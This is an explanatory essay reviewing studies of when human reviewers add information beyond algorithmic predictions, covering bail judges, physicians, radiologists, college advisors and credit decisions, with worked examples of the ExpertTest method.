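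*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners. It used 92 effect sizes, standardised measures of the difference between clinical and statistical methods, from 67 studies published over 56 years. In the most rigorous group of 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of those 48 favoured the formula, 38% showed little difference and 10% favoured the clinician.

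These results justify favouring a tested formula by default, though ties were common and the formula's advantage was often small. They are weaker evidence about human review, because most such studies compared a person working alone with a formula working alone. A reviewer sees the formula's answer first and can accept it except in the few cases where she knows better.

### Why formulas win when averages decide

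Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition when the question has a short list of possible answers, the person and the formula receive the same data, and both are scored by their average result.

The proof begins by sorting cases into groups with identical data. Every case in a group gets the same prediction, p. Let q be the share of the group in which the event happens, and let S be the penalty for a prediction, given what happened. The average penalty in the group is then

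q × S(p, event) + (1 − q) × S(p, no event).

The best prediction is the probability p that gives the smallest average penalty. It depends only on q, the share of the group who succeed, and on the scoring method. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 75% of a group succeed, predicting 0.75 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.1875, while predicting certain success gives 0.25. No single prediction for the group does better than 0.75, its past rate.

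Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of a score determines which decisions are best. It also explains the random row in the table above. A clinician who has only the formula's data, and treats two patients with identical data differently, has no information that distinguishes them.

### What the argument leaves open

The proof concerns the best possible formula, chosen by someone who already knows q. Real formulas estimate q from past cases, and can do so badly. Recht warns that developers may use too few facts or uninformative ones, and that a formula loses accuracy as the population changes. Medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. With the same data, an experienced person could beat an outdated formula, but updating the formula might then help as much as keeping the person.

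Unshared data removes the second condition. Suppose a clinician knows something about 100 of the 1,000 patients that is not in the record, and 60 of those 100 fail. The clinician can now split the single group into two. In the other 900, 190 patients fail and 710 succeed. Predicting failure for the 100 and success for the 900 gives 770 correct answers, the same total as before. A formula that received the clinician's fact could also reach 770, so the advantage lasts only while the fact stays out of the record, which may be a long time for the same reasons that people leave commercial facts unwritten.

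Open-ended questions fall outside the first condition. Whether a supplier will deliver late has two possible answers, but there is no short list of ways to word a liability clause, or of concessions that might persuade the supplier to accept one. Meehl thought such questions required expertise. His argument is weaker now that language models can draft clauses. Lawyers can also score the drafts, as in the contract benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare average performance again, but those averages measure only what the lawyers included in their criteria.

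A person may also have aims that the score omits. Recht writes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that actuarial evaluations do not capture. If the supplier scores credit decisions only by whether customers pay, an account manager who lends to a struggling distributor to keep a foothold in its region will look like a poor forecaster, even though she may have forecast the risk accurately and thought it worth taking. But a manager who forecast badly could give the same explanation. It is more convincing if she named the aim when she made the decision and the supplier agrees that it shares that aim.

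### How judges' overrides turned out

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or goes free until then. Their overrides make a good test because the law can limit judges to one aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a city where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, that is, of the defendant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests and recommends release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

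Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To get round this, Angelova and colleagues compared judges, who each saw a similar mix of defendants because the court's rota assigned cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the conduct of those defendants shows roughly how the whole group would have behaved. Where no judge released quite everyone, they extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

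They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 85% with the lowest scores. Matching the rates keeps a difference in strictness from being mistaken for better knowledge, so the comparison measures only how well each of them ranked defendants by risk.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The second estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them.

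The main finding held in other checks. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so a special concern about serious crime does not explain the result. 95% of judges did worse than a more advanced algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% figure in the abstract of the journal version.

The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain all the differences between judges, because their performance in the first half of their cases helped predict their performance in the second. Years of experience did not predict skill, though former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

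Strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information available to it in much the same way. They seem to have differed in how they used other information about the defendants. Weaker judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was much help in predicting risk. They were more likely than the stronger judges to release defendants with aggravating factors in their files, although these factors did predict misconduct.

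Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed. Such an arrest is as vivid as a broken leg, but it is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do.

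These judges had little chance to learn anything in person, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. Much of what they knew that the algorithm didn't was therefore already on paper, and the city could have added it to the formula. An account manager who speaks to a customer every week may have more to contribute than these judges. The court data also don't show how sure the judges were of each override, so Meehl's proposal remains untested here. Even a weak judge may have done well in the clearest cases.

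Earlier studies of another criminal justice tool, the YLS/CMI, also found that overrides made its predictions less accurate. The tool grades young offenders' risk of reoffending and lets clinicians change the grade in exceptional cases. Parent et al. (2022) cite these studies in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*.

### What later research adds

Algorithms do not always outperform judges. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on predictive tools in criminal courts and call the comparisons between people and algorithms mixed. They describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which suggested that following an algorithm's release decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. But Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations of a widely used American tool, the Public Safety Assessment, misclassified more defendants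 than judges working alone did and were needlessly harsh on cash bail. Some of that gap may come from where the tool sets its cut-off rather than how it ranks defendants, but a judge who followed every recommendation would still have made more mistakes than one working alone.

Rambachan (2024), using the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues, estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Decisions improved when an algorithm replaced the judges only in cases where such errors occurred. When the algorithm made every decision, whether it did better than the judges depended on how one weighed release against misconduct. These results favour limiting discretion where it demonstrably fails, rather than abolishing it.

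The first randomised field trial of such a tool covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who received none. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing. The trial tested whether advice helps judges, so it can't show whether judges were right to reject the other 30% or so of recommendations.

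Sentencing overrides are harder to judge than bail overrides, because a sentencing judge may also consider punishment and deterrence. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia departed from an algorithm's advice partly because of defendants' age, employment and marital status, usually towards leniency. A higher reoffending rate would not prove those decisions wrong if the judges had a legitimate reason for mercy. But the departures also led to longer sentences for Black defendants, which no legitimate aim of sentencing would justify.

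A judge may also follow or reject a recommendation because of who will take the blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because it made leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The election probably made releasing the wrong person riskier for the judges without giving them any new information about whom to detain.

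## How can one test whether reviewers know something the system does not?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the bail judges they studied ranked defendants by risk less accurately than the algorithm did. That is a reason not to let those judges decide alone, but they may still have had useful information that the algorithm lacked. A person can know an important fact and still forecast badly by giving it too much weight or misreading everything else. Comparing reviewers' accuracy with a system's therefore can't show whether the reviewers know something that would improve the system.

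### How a worse forecaster can know more

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with a simple equation:

Y = X + U + noise

Y is the outcome, X is the information in the record, and U is private information. An algorithm that receives only X does best by predicting that Y will equal X. The reviewer knows both X and U but uses them crudely, scoring each as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, then adding the two scores. Her inconsistency adds more noise.

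Suppose Y is the change in a distributor's orders next quarter, in thousands of pounds. The record indicates a rise or fall of 10, and news that only the account manager has heard adds or subtracts 3. Nothing else affects Y. The table compares the algorithm with a manager who uses the news and a manager who scores only the record.

| Record (X) | News (U) | Actual change (Y) | Algorithm | Manager who uses the news | Manager who ignores it |
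|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +3 | +13 | +10 | +2 | +1 |
| +10 | −3 | +7 | +10 | 0 | +1 |
| −10 | +3 | −7 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| −10 | −3 | −13 | −10 | −2 | −1 |
| Average error | | | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Both managers' average error is three times the algorithm's. But one manager uses the news, and anyone who has the record can work out the news from her predictions. If the record is good and she predicts 2, the news must be good and orders will rise by 13. If she predicts 0, they will rise by 7. The other manager's predictions add nothing because anyone could work them out from the record. Rescaling doesn't reveal this difference either. Even when multiplied by 6.5, the multiple that reduces the error most, the better-informed manager's predictions are still off by 3.5 on average.

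In practice the supplier does not record U. If it did, it would give that news to the algorithm. It has to tell the two managers apart using only the records, the outcomes and the managers' judgements.

### The hypothesis that reviewers add nothing

Write Ŷ for the reviewer's judgement. The hypothesis that she adds nothing is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X, or in symbols

Y ⟂ Ŷ | X.

This means that her judgement does not help predict the outcome among cases with the same record. Suppose clinicians look at 1,000 patients with the same score as Meehl's Jones and pick out the 100 they think likely to fail. If the hypothesis is true, those 100 should fail at about the same rate as the other 900. If 40 of the 100 fail, compared with 23% of the other 900, the hypothesis is false and the clinicians know something that the score does not capture.

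Forty in 100 is still below the break-even rate for overruling the formula, but a clinic could use the clinicians' warnings in other ways, such as seeing those 100 patients more often.

Rejecting the hypothesis shows that reviewers are using something missing from the record. No algorithm that uses only that record, including ones nobody has built yet, could make the same distinctions, because an algorithm can't systematically separate two cases with identical inputs. A firm can also run the test with X as one model's prediction, but the result then shows only whether reviewers add to that model, and a better model might make them unnecessary.

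### ExpertTest, step by step

Alur and colleagues call their test of the hypothesis ExpertTest. It works as follows:

1. Pair cases whose records are identical, or as close as possible, using each case only once.
2. Count the errors that the reviewers made in the paired cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Count the errors in the shuffled data.
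5. Repeat the shuffle many times, and work out how often the shuffled decisions do better than the real ones. Settle each tie with a coin toss.

If the reviewers use only the record, chance determines which of two cases with identical records got which decision, so the real decisions should do about as well as a typical shuffle. If shuffled decisions rarely do as well, the reviewers were probably using something outside the record to tell the cases apart. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do better, with a small correction for the number of shuffles. It estimates how often reviewers with no extra information would do this well by luck.

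For a few cases, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose an account manager predicts which of 12 distributors will pay late next quarter, and the supplier does not act on her predictions. The distributors form six pairs, and the two distributors in each pair have identical ledgers.

| Pair | What happened | What she predicted | Errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | late, on time | late, on time | 0 | 2 |
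| B | late, on time | late, on time | 0 | 2 |
| C | late, on time | late, on time | 0 | 2 |
| D | late, on time | on time, late | 2 | 0 |
| E | on time, on time | late, on time | 1 | 1 |
| F | late, on time | on time, on time | 1 | 1 |

She made four errors. Pairs E and F contribute two errors however the coins fall, so only A to D matter, and their coins can fall in 16 equally likely ways. One of these gets all four pairs right, leaving two errors, which beats her. Four get three pairs right, which ties with her, and the other 11 do worse. Counting each tie as half a win, the shuffled decisions beat her in three of 16 cases, or 19%. That is weak evidence that she knows anything. But if she had the same success rate in 40 pairs that mattered, getting 30 right, chance alone would produce a result at least as good only about once in 900 tries.

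Swapping two decisions changes the number of errors only when both the decisions and the outcomes differ. The swap then adds or removes one missed late payer and one false alarm, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Swapping also leaves the number of "late" predictions unchanged, so a manager can't do well merely by being strict.

Real records rarely match exactly. If one distributor in a pair has paid late three times and the other twice, the manager may be reacting to the ledger itself. Alur and colleagues work out how much this can mislead. The chance of wrongly crediting reviewers with extra information is at most

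α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1),

where α is the chosen cut-off for the p-value, L is the number of pairs and K is the number of shuffles. The remaining term, ε, measures how badly the worst pair is matched. If the reviewers used only the record, a perfectly matched pair would be equally likely to have its decisions either way round, and ε is the largest departure from that even chance. With perfect matches, 1,000 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, the limit is about 0.051. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, it rises to about 0.146. Adding pairs makes the test more sensitive, but each added pair tends to be a worse match.

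### What emergency-room physicians knew

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. A physician had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. Doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score to help with this decision. It combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, but omits whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A physician can ask the patient about them.

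The researchers counted three outcomes as bad: an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, and a return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They treated admission as correct for patients who had a bad outcome and discharge as correct for everyone else. They then compared the physicians' decisions with rules that admit every patient above some score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Patients with bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
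|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 0.53 | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule has an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.55 for the physicians. But it would send home 27% of the patients with bad outcomes, or roughly 410 people, while the physicians sent home about 15. The physicians were trying to avoid missed cases, which accuracy doesn't reflect because a needless admission lowers it as much as sending home someone who then dies. The rule that admits everyone with a score above 0 is about as cautious as the physicians were and slightly less accurate.

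ExpertTest shows that the physicians also had information that the score lacks. Among 500 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions made them worse in 21 pairs and better in two. It made no difference in the other 477, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If swapping were equally likely to help or hurt in each of the 23 pairs where it did make a difference, it would hurt in at least 21 of them about once in 30,000 tries. Among 1,000 such pairs, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 and better in two.

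With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one and the p-value was 0.061. A small hospital that ran the test on so few patients might have concluded that its physicians knew nothing the system didn't, when it had too few informative pairs to tell.

The outcome data may slightly favour the physicians. A patient who went home and then sought treatment outside this hospital system would count as a correct discharge. Admission may also make an urgent procedure more likely, which would link decisions to outcomes even if the physicians had no private information. A specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decided on the procedure, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

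If these biases are small, the study is good evidence that physicians can find something the nine facts leave out. It is weaker evidence that a hospital will always need physicians to find it, because if their advantage came mainly from asking about blood thinners, the hospital could add that question to the form.

### Cases that look alike to every permitted model

Even nine facts produce few exact matches. When the same researchers sorted 2,893 of the patients by those facts, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Testing physicians separately in each group at the usual 5% level would produce about 33 false alarms. A company that gives a language model all its correspondence with customers would have no two identical records. Alur and colleagues cite a proof that no test of conditional independence can work for every kind of data.

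Their later work accepts a weaker claim in return for larger groups. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start with a class of permitted models, such as every decision tree that asks at most five questions in a row. They call a group of cases indistinguishable if no permitted model can tell its members apart in any way that helps to predict the outcome. Formally, for every permitted model f and a small tolerance α (here not a cut-off for a p-value), the covariance between its predictions and the outcomes within group S must satisfy

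|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The records in a group may look quite different from one another, as long as the permitted models can't use the differences.

The method divides all cases into such groups and, within each one, fits a line that predicts the outcome from the reviewer's judgement. Suppose half the patients in a group need treatment, but no permitted model can distinguish them from the rest. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.25. If a physician classifies 80% of each half correctly, predicting 0.8 for the patients she thinks need treatment and 0.2 for the others reduces the error to 0.16. In general, the squared error falls by at least four times the square of the covariance between the reviewer's judgement and the outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect groups. If the judgement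 doesn't track the outcome within a group, the fitted line is flat and the judgement has no effect on the prediction.

One such test compared three radiologists with eight models from a public competition at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the models. But all eight models reported the condition in 148 cases (29.6%), and among those cases the radiologists recognised between 19% and 48% of the patients who didn't have it.

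The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, so she made 41 errors to the models' 42. Another also made 41, and the third made 51. As final answers, two radiologists' readings were barely better than the models' and the third's were worse, but the readings were more useful as evidence. Of the 35 patients the first radiologist cleared, 49% had the condition, compared with 79% of the other 113. A hospital could use that difference to decide whom to examine again.

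The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no information the models lacked. They read it differently from the eight models tested, but a newer model might read it as they did. The answers counted as correct were the majority vote of five other radiologists, which could favour people with the same training.

A second experiment used a much larger class of models. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model built from 33 features of the photographs was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. The human guesses still helped to predict success within subsets of photographs that decision trees of up to five questions could not usefully divide.

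*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) offers a more practical test with the emergency-room patients, using decision trees of up to three questions to reduce the 669 groups to seven. The physicians' decisions still tracked outcomes within these larger groups, so the physicians did know something extra. Adding their decisions to the predictions for all 724 held-out patients lowered the average squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Any gain may be limited to particular groups, and identifying them could help a hospital choose the patients for whom a physician's opinion is most useful.

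### When the reviewer's action changes the outcome

ExpertTest treats a decision as a forecast that has no effect on the outcome, but many reviewers are trying to change the outcome. A college advisor who learns that a student can't walk far may arrange classes in nearby buildings, and if the student then gets good grades, the advisor has helped cause them.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to this kind of work. They used data from a randomised trial of advising at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisors decided what to do. Of the 1,037 students in the trial, 520 received intensive advising. Five advisors held 5,269 meetings with them and logged which of 20 standard actions they took. After four years the advised students had higher grades on average, and after six years more of them had graduated.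 This shows that the programme as a whole worked, but not how much of the benefit came from the advisors' judgement.

Schechtman and colleagues define an action as expertly targeted if it meets three conditions:

- It improves the student's outcome.
- The advisor chose it because of something the algorithm didn't have.
- It helps this student more than it would help one for whom that fact was different.

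They then prove that records, actions and outcomes alone can't establish all this. To do so, they construct two causal models that produce exactly the same data, although only one includes expertly targeted action.

Suppose 100 students have identical records and an advisor recommends a tutor to 50 of them. Of those 50, 40 get high grades, compared with 30 of the other 50. Perhaps the advisor found the students whom a tutor could help. Only 20 of them would have done well without one, and a tutor would have made no difference to the other 50. Or perhaps she recommended a tutor to keen students who asked for one, and 40 of them would have done well anyway. The college's data would be the same in both cases, but the advisor was responsible for 20 of the high grades in the first case and none in the second.

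The adapted test can still rule out expert targeting. If advisors target their actions expertly, actions and outcomes will be related among students with the same record, unless two effects cancel exactly. The researchers swapped actions within pairs of similar students and looked for both positive and negative relationships, since good advisors may act most often for students who are doing badly. They found one for five of the 20 actions. Recommending a schedule was associated with staying enrolled, and developing a degree plan with high grades. Asking a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about progress were all associated with lower grades.

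Those five actions made up 5,615 of the 8,385 that remained after data cleaning, or 67%. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that about two in three of the advisors' interventions were plausibly targeted using outside context. This figure is better read as an upper limit for the five actions than as a count of expert decisions, because it includes every use of an action that passed, and advisors recommended a schedule to most students by default. The corrected p-values for the five actions were between 0.040 and 0.050, just below the usual cut-off. Actions in the first year showed no significant relationship with results after four years.

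The researchers matched students on facts from enrolment, such as school grades, and on the current term, but not on their later college grades. An advisor who saw last term's poor results and warned the student could pass the test without knowing anything that software couldn't also have used.

The advisors' notes help fill this gap. They record a health condition that limited walking, a family without a permanent home, and a student who was at college mainly to please his or her father. Such details would be hard to anticipate when designing a database. But of the 166 reasons coded for asking a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, which often meant that the student had missed an appointment or never made one, and a calendar could record that. The notes also show that some students asked for the help they got, so some of the relationship between actions and outcomes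 probably came from the students' own plans.

A college could learn more from a trial than from the logs. When an advisor and the software disagree on a low-stakes decision, the college could choose at random which to follow. Comparing the results would show whether the advisors' choices helped, but the college would still need the advisors' reasons to learn what they knew.

### Missing outcomes and other aims

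Credit decisions add a problem that the hospital data largely avoided. A hospital can find out whether a discharged patient comes back, but if the supplier refuses to raise a distributor's limit, it never learns whether the distributor would have repaid the larger debt. Half of a pair's outcomes may be missing as a result. If the supplier raises the limit, the extra credit may keep the distributor in business or encourage it to borrow too much. The supplier can avoid some of this by asking managers to predict something it will observe either way, such as whether the distributor pays its existing invoices on time, and recording those predictions before anyone acts on them.

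When records are very detailed, Alur and colleagues suggest that two models can replace the pairs. One predicts outcomes from the record alone, and the other also receives the reviewers' judgements. If the second predicts better on new cases, the judgements probably contain useful information. However, this comparison doesn't give the same kind of p-value, and it still needs outcomes that the reviewers didn't influence.

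The result also depends on which outcome the firm chooses as Y. The manager who lends to keep a foothold in a region may fail a test based on repayment, but the supplier could rerun the test using profit from the region over the next three years. If a contract lawyer gave up a liability cap to keep a supplier friendly, the company would first have to decide what counts as a good result.

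## Does knowing the borrower improve an automated credit decision?

Loan officers used to learn about borrowers by dealing with them directly. By the mid-1990s, according to *Technology, the Nature of Information, and FinTech Marketplace Lending* (2018), American retail lenders had largely replaced this contact with credit-bureau data on how people had repaid earlier debts. The officers had gathered what economists call soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to reduce to numbers, such as a borrower's reasons for paying late. Many business lenders still collect it, and several field studies have examined what happens when people who may have it can change a score-based decision.

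### What a call or a visit can reveal

An officer can call the borrower, visit its premises, ask another supplier for a reference, or ask why its cash ran low. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reproduces notes that suppliers kept about their business customers. One reads "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Another explains that a customer was short of cash because a shop had closed, but that it expected to reopen in the spring and was paying its critical suppliers first. A supplier the customer can't do without will probably be paid soon, while the rest may wait for months.

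In a third note, someone who works for a struggling customer apologises for the company's silence. He writes that he is often asked to delay cashing his own pay cheque, but that the company will eventually pay because the supplier gave it generous terms from the start. Costello and colleagues treat the note as a sign that the customer will pay despite its weak finances. The admission about the pay cheques seems more credible than the promise, since a customer that wants more time has an obvious reason to promise payment.

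Soft information can change a decision by distinguishing between applicants who get the same score. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, quote a loan officer who noted that an applicant with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. Suppose that a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 12%, and that 20% of applicants with a pending lawsuit default. Three-quarters of these applicants are defendants, who default 24% of the time, and the rest are plaintiffs, who default 8% of the time. If the lender telephones to ask which side an applicant is on, it can approve the plaintiffs, whom it would otherwise have refused. It still refuses the defendants, whose estimated risk rises from 20% to 24%.

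### An experiment with a slider

Costello and colleagues tested whether giving lenders more discretion improves their results. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. Its model predicts whether each customer will pay on time and uses the prediction to set a score and a recommended credit limit. On 30 November 2018, about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider that let them raise or lower the limit. An email told them to use it if they had information about a customer that the model lacked. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment.

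Suppliers in both groups already had some freedom to depart from the recommendation, and before the experiment the credit they gave differed from it by about 51% on average. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with automated ones. Credit2B didn't save the slider positions, so the researchers inferred them from how much credit each supplier gave. The gap between credit and recommendation grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group. Total credit didn't detectably change. The suppliers made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and moved credit from the safest-rated customers towards those with lower scores.

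Costello and colleagues report that over the next two months, the slider group had a 13% larger reduction in the share of current debt that became overdue. Fewer of its debts went to collection agencies, and its customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit agency, rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale. The gains came mainly from private firms with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. Among listed companies, and private firms with such accounts, the slider made no clear difference to late payment, perhaps because the model already had most of the useful information about them.

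Late payment increased among customers with many competing suppliers. Suppliers may have accepted this risk to win business, since orders rose more in the slider group. Costello and colleagues put the extra rise at 68%, but they measured orders on a logarithmic scale, where their effect of 0.679 means that orders almost doubled relative to the other group. The margin of error is wide, from an increase of about 4% to one of 270%. A jump as large as the estimate is hard to explain when total credit hardly moved, unless customers were ordering for later delivery. The data also include only each supplier's total orders, so they can't show whether the customers who got more credit placed the extra orders.

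### Were the suppliers using what they knew?

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that private information explains these results. The extra departures from the model were concentrated among newer clients, about whom the lender had had less time to gather soft information. The gap between credit and the model's recommendation grew by 23 percentage points for newer clients and by only 9 for older ones. The departures also appeared larger for listed companies than for private ones, although lenders can learn much more about listed companies from public sources.

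The second point carries less weight because the study had few observations of listed companies, so the difference could be due to chance. The first is more serious. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers carefully at the start, when the model has few transactions with them to learn from. This is plausible, since an account manager may visit a new customer's warehouse before the first order and not go back for years.

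Sutherland also considers an explanation based on salience. The slider came with an email, a webinar and a banner on the supplier's home page, which may have led suppliers to look harder at their accounts and find facts that were already there. The experiment could have separated the slider's effect from that of a reminder if Credit2B had emailed the other group asking them to review their customers' limits.

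Some of the evidence points to private information. Suppliers had written at least one comment about the customer in 18% of the cases where they departed most from the recommendation, compared with 6% of the rest. Late payment also fell by similar amounts among newer and older customers, even though the adjustments were more concentrated on newer ones. But two months is a short time to judge credit, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The study is reasonable evidence that discretion helped these suppliers, but weaker evidence that soft information was the reason.

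### Loan officers who decide after an AI

Chen and colleagues studied a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses and whose loan officers wrote comments explaining their decisions. The company relied on loan officers until 2020 and on an AI system alone from 2021 to mid-2023. When regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses, and the system rejected so many applicants that the business no longer grew as the company wanted. The company then brought in new officers to make the final decisions.

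The system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then spends about 30 minutes online with the applicant and the colleague who brought in the application, and can change any part of the recommendation. The study covers 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The system had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, officers lent 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for about 25 months, while the system recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for about 17 months.

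To measure the officers' contribution, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the system's terms. In their example, the system recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approves 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower draws and repays 100,000, and the company makes 5,933 yuan. Because the system's limit is half the officer's, the researchers assume the borrower would have drawn half as much, which would have made the company 3,491 yuan at the higher rate. The officer's contribution is the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

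By this measure, officers improved on the system in 52% of cases but reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount borrowed, because their worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained. The average is weak evidence of whether the company was right to hire them. The calculation assumes that the system would have lent on the terms it listed, even where it had recommended refusal. An officer who made a profitable loan at 14% may therefore get a negative mark because the system listed 18%, although following the system would have meant no loan. An officer whose borrower defaults can also score too well, because the measure counts only the difference between two losses when a refusal would have avoided both.

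Comparisons between loans are more informative. The table shows how much the officers' contribution differed when a loan had a particular feature, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

| Feature | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | |
| Comment mentions family support | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Comment is unusually long | 26.9% | +0.52 |
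| Comment mentions suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| **Ties and targets** | | |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Rate is no higher than the colleague who brought in the loan suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals that day | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
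| **Limits on attention and experience** | | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Officer approved the loan in the half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
| Officer approved the loan in a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.24 |

Family support had the largest positive effect. One food processor's son, for example, was willing to help pay the interest. Comments about supply chains also included facts missing from databases. One borrower had credit from a large Shanghai company, secured on money its customers owed it, but the details did not appear in its online credit report. Chen and colleagues found that soft information helped most when officers overruled a refusal, since that is when they would most need a fact the system lacked.

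Officers wrote the comments to justify their approvals, so they may have thought of some of the reasons afterwards. But if all the reasons had been excuses, loans with more information about the borrower in the comments would probably not have performed better.

The negative effects of ties and targets are examples of an agency problem, which arises when someone who decides on another's behalf has different interests. The lender wanted profitable loans, but an officer could earn a larger bonus by approving more loans. The company put a screen in the officers' meeting room that showed everyone's approvals in real time. The figure for low rates needs some caution, because Chen and colleagues could not observe whether the officer and the colleague were friends, and charging less interest reduces profit even if the two were strangers.

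Existing loans had the largest effect. An officer has to work out how each debt affects the borrower's ability to repay, while the system already has the borrower's credit records and can combine them easily. This is mostly hard information, so more conversation with the borrower would not necessarily help. The effects of dinner time and peak hours disappeared when the researchers considered all the features together. No single feature explained much of the difference between loans, so a lender could not use one alone to predict which decisions would go wrong.

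### When a machine lends alone

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human underwriters with full automation. One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States randomly assigned about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships to either its underwriters or a machine. About 140,000 became loans. The loans approved by underwriters earned a profit of 26.4%, and those approved by the machine earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, although they paid interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

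The profit figures cover only applications that became loans. A lender that rejected more of its marginal applicants could earn more per loan but less overall. The difference in defaults is hard to dismiss, though, because applications were randomly assigned to a person or the machine.

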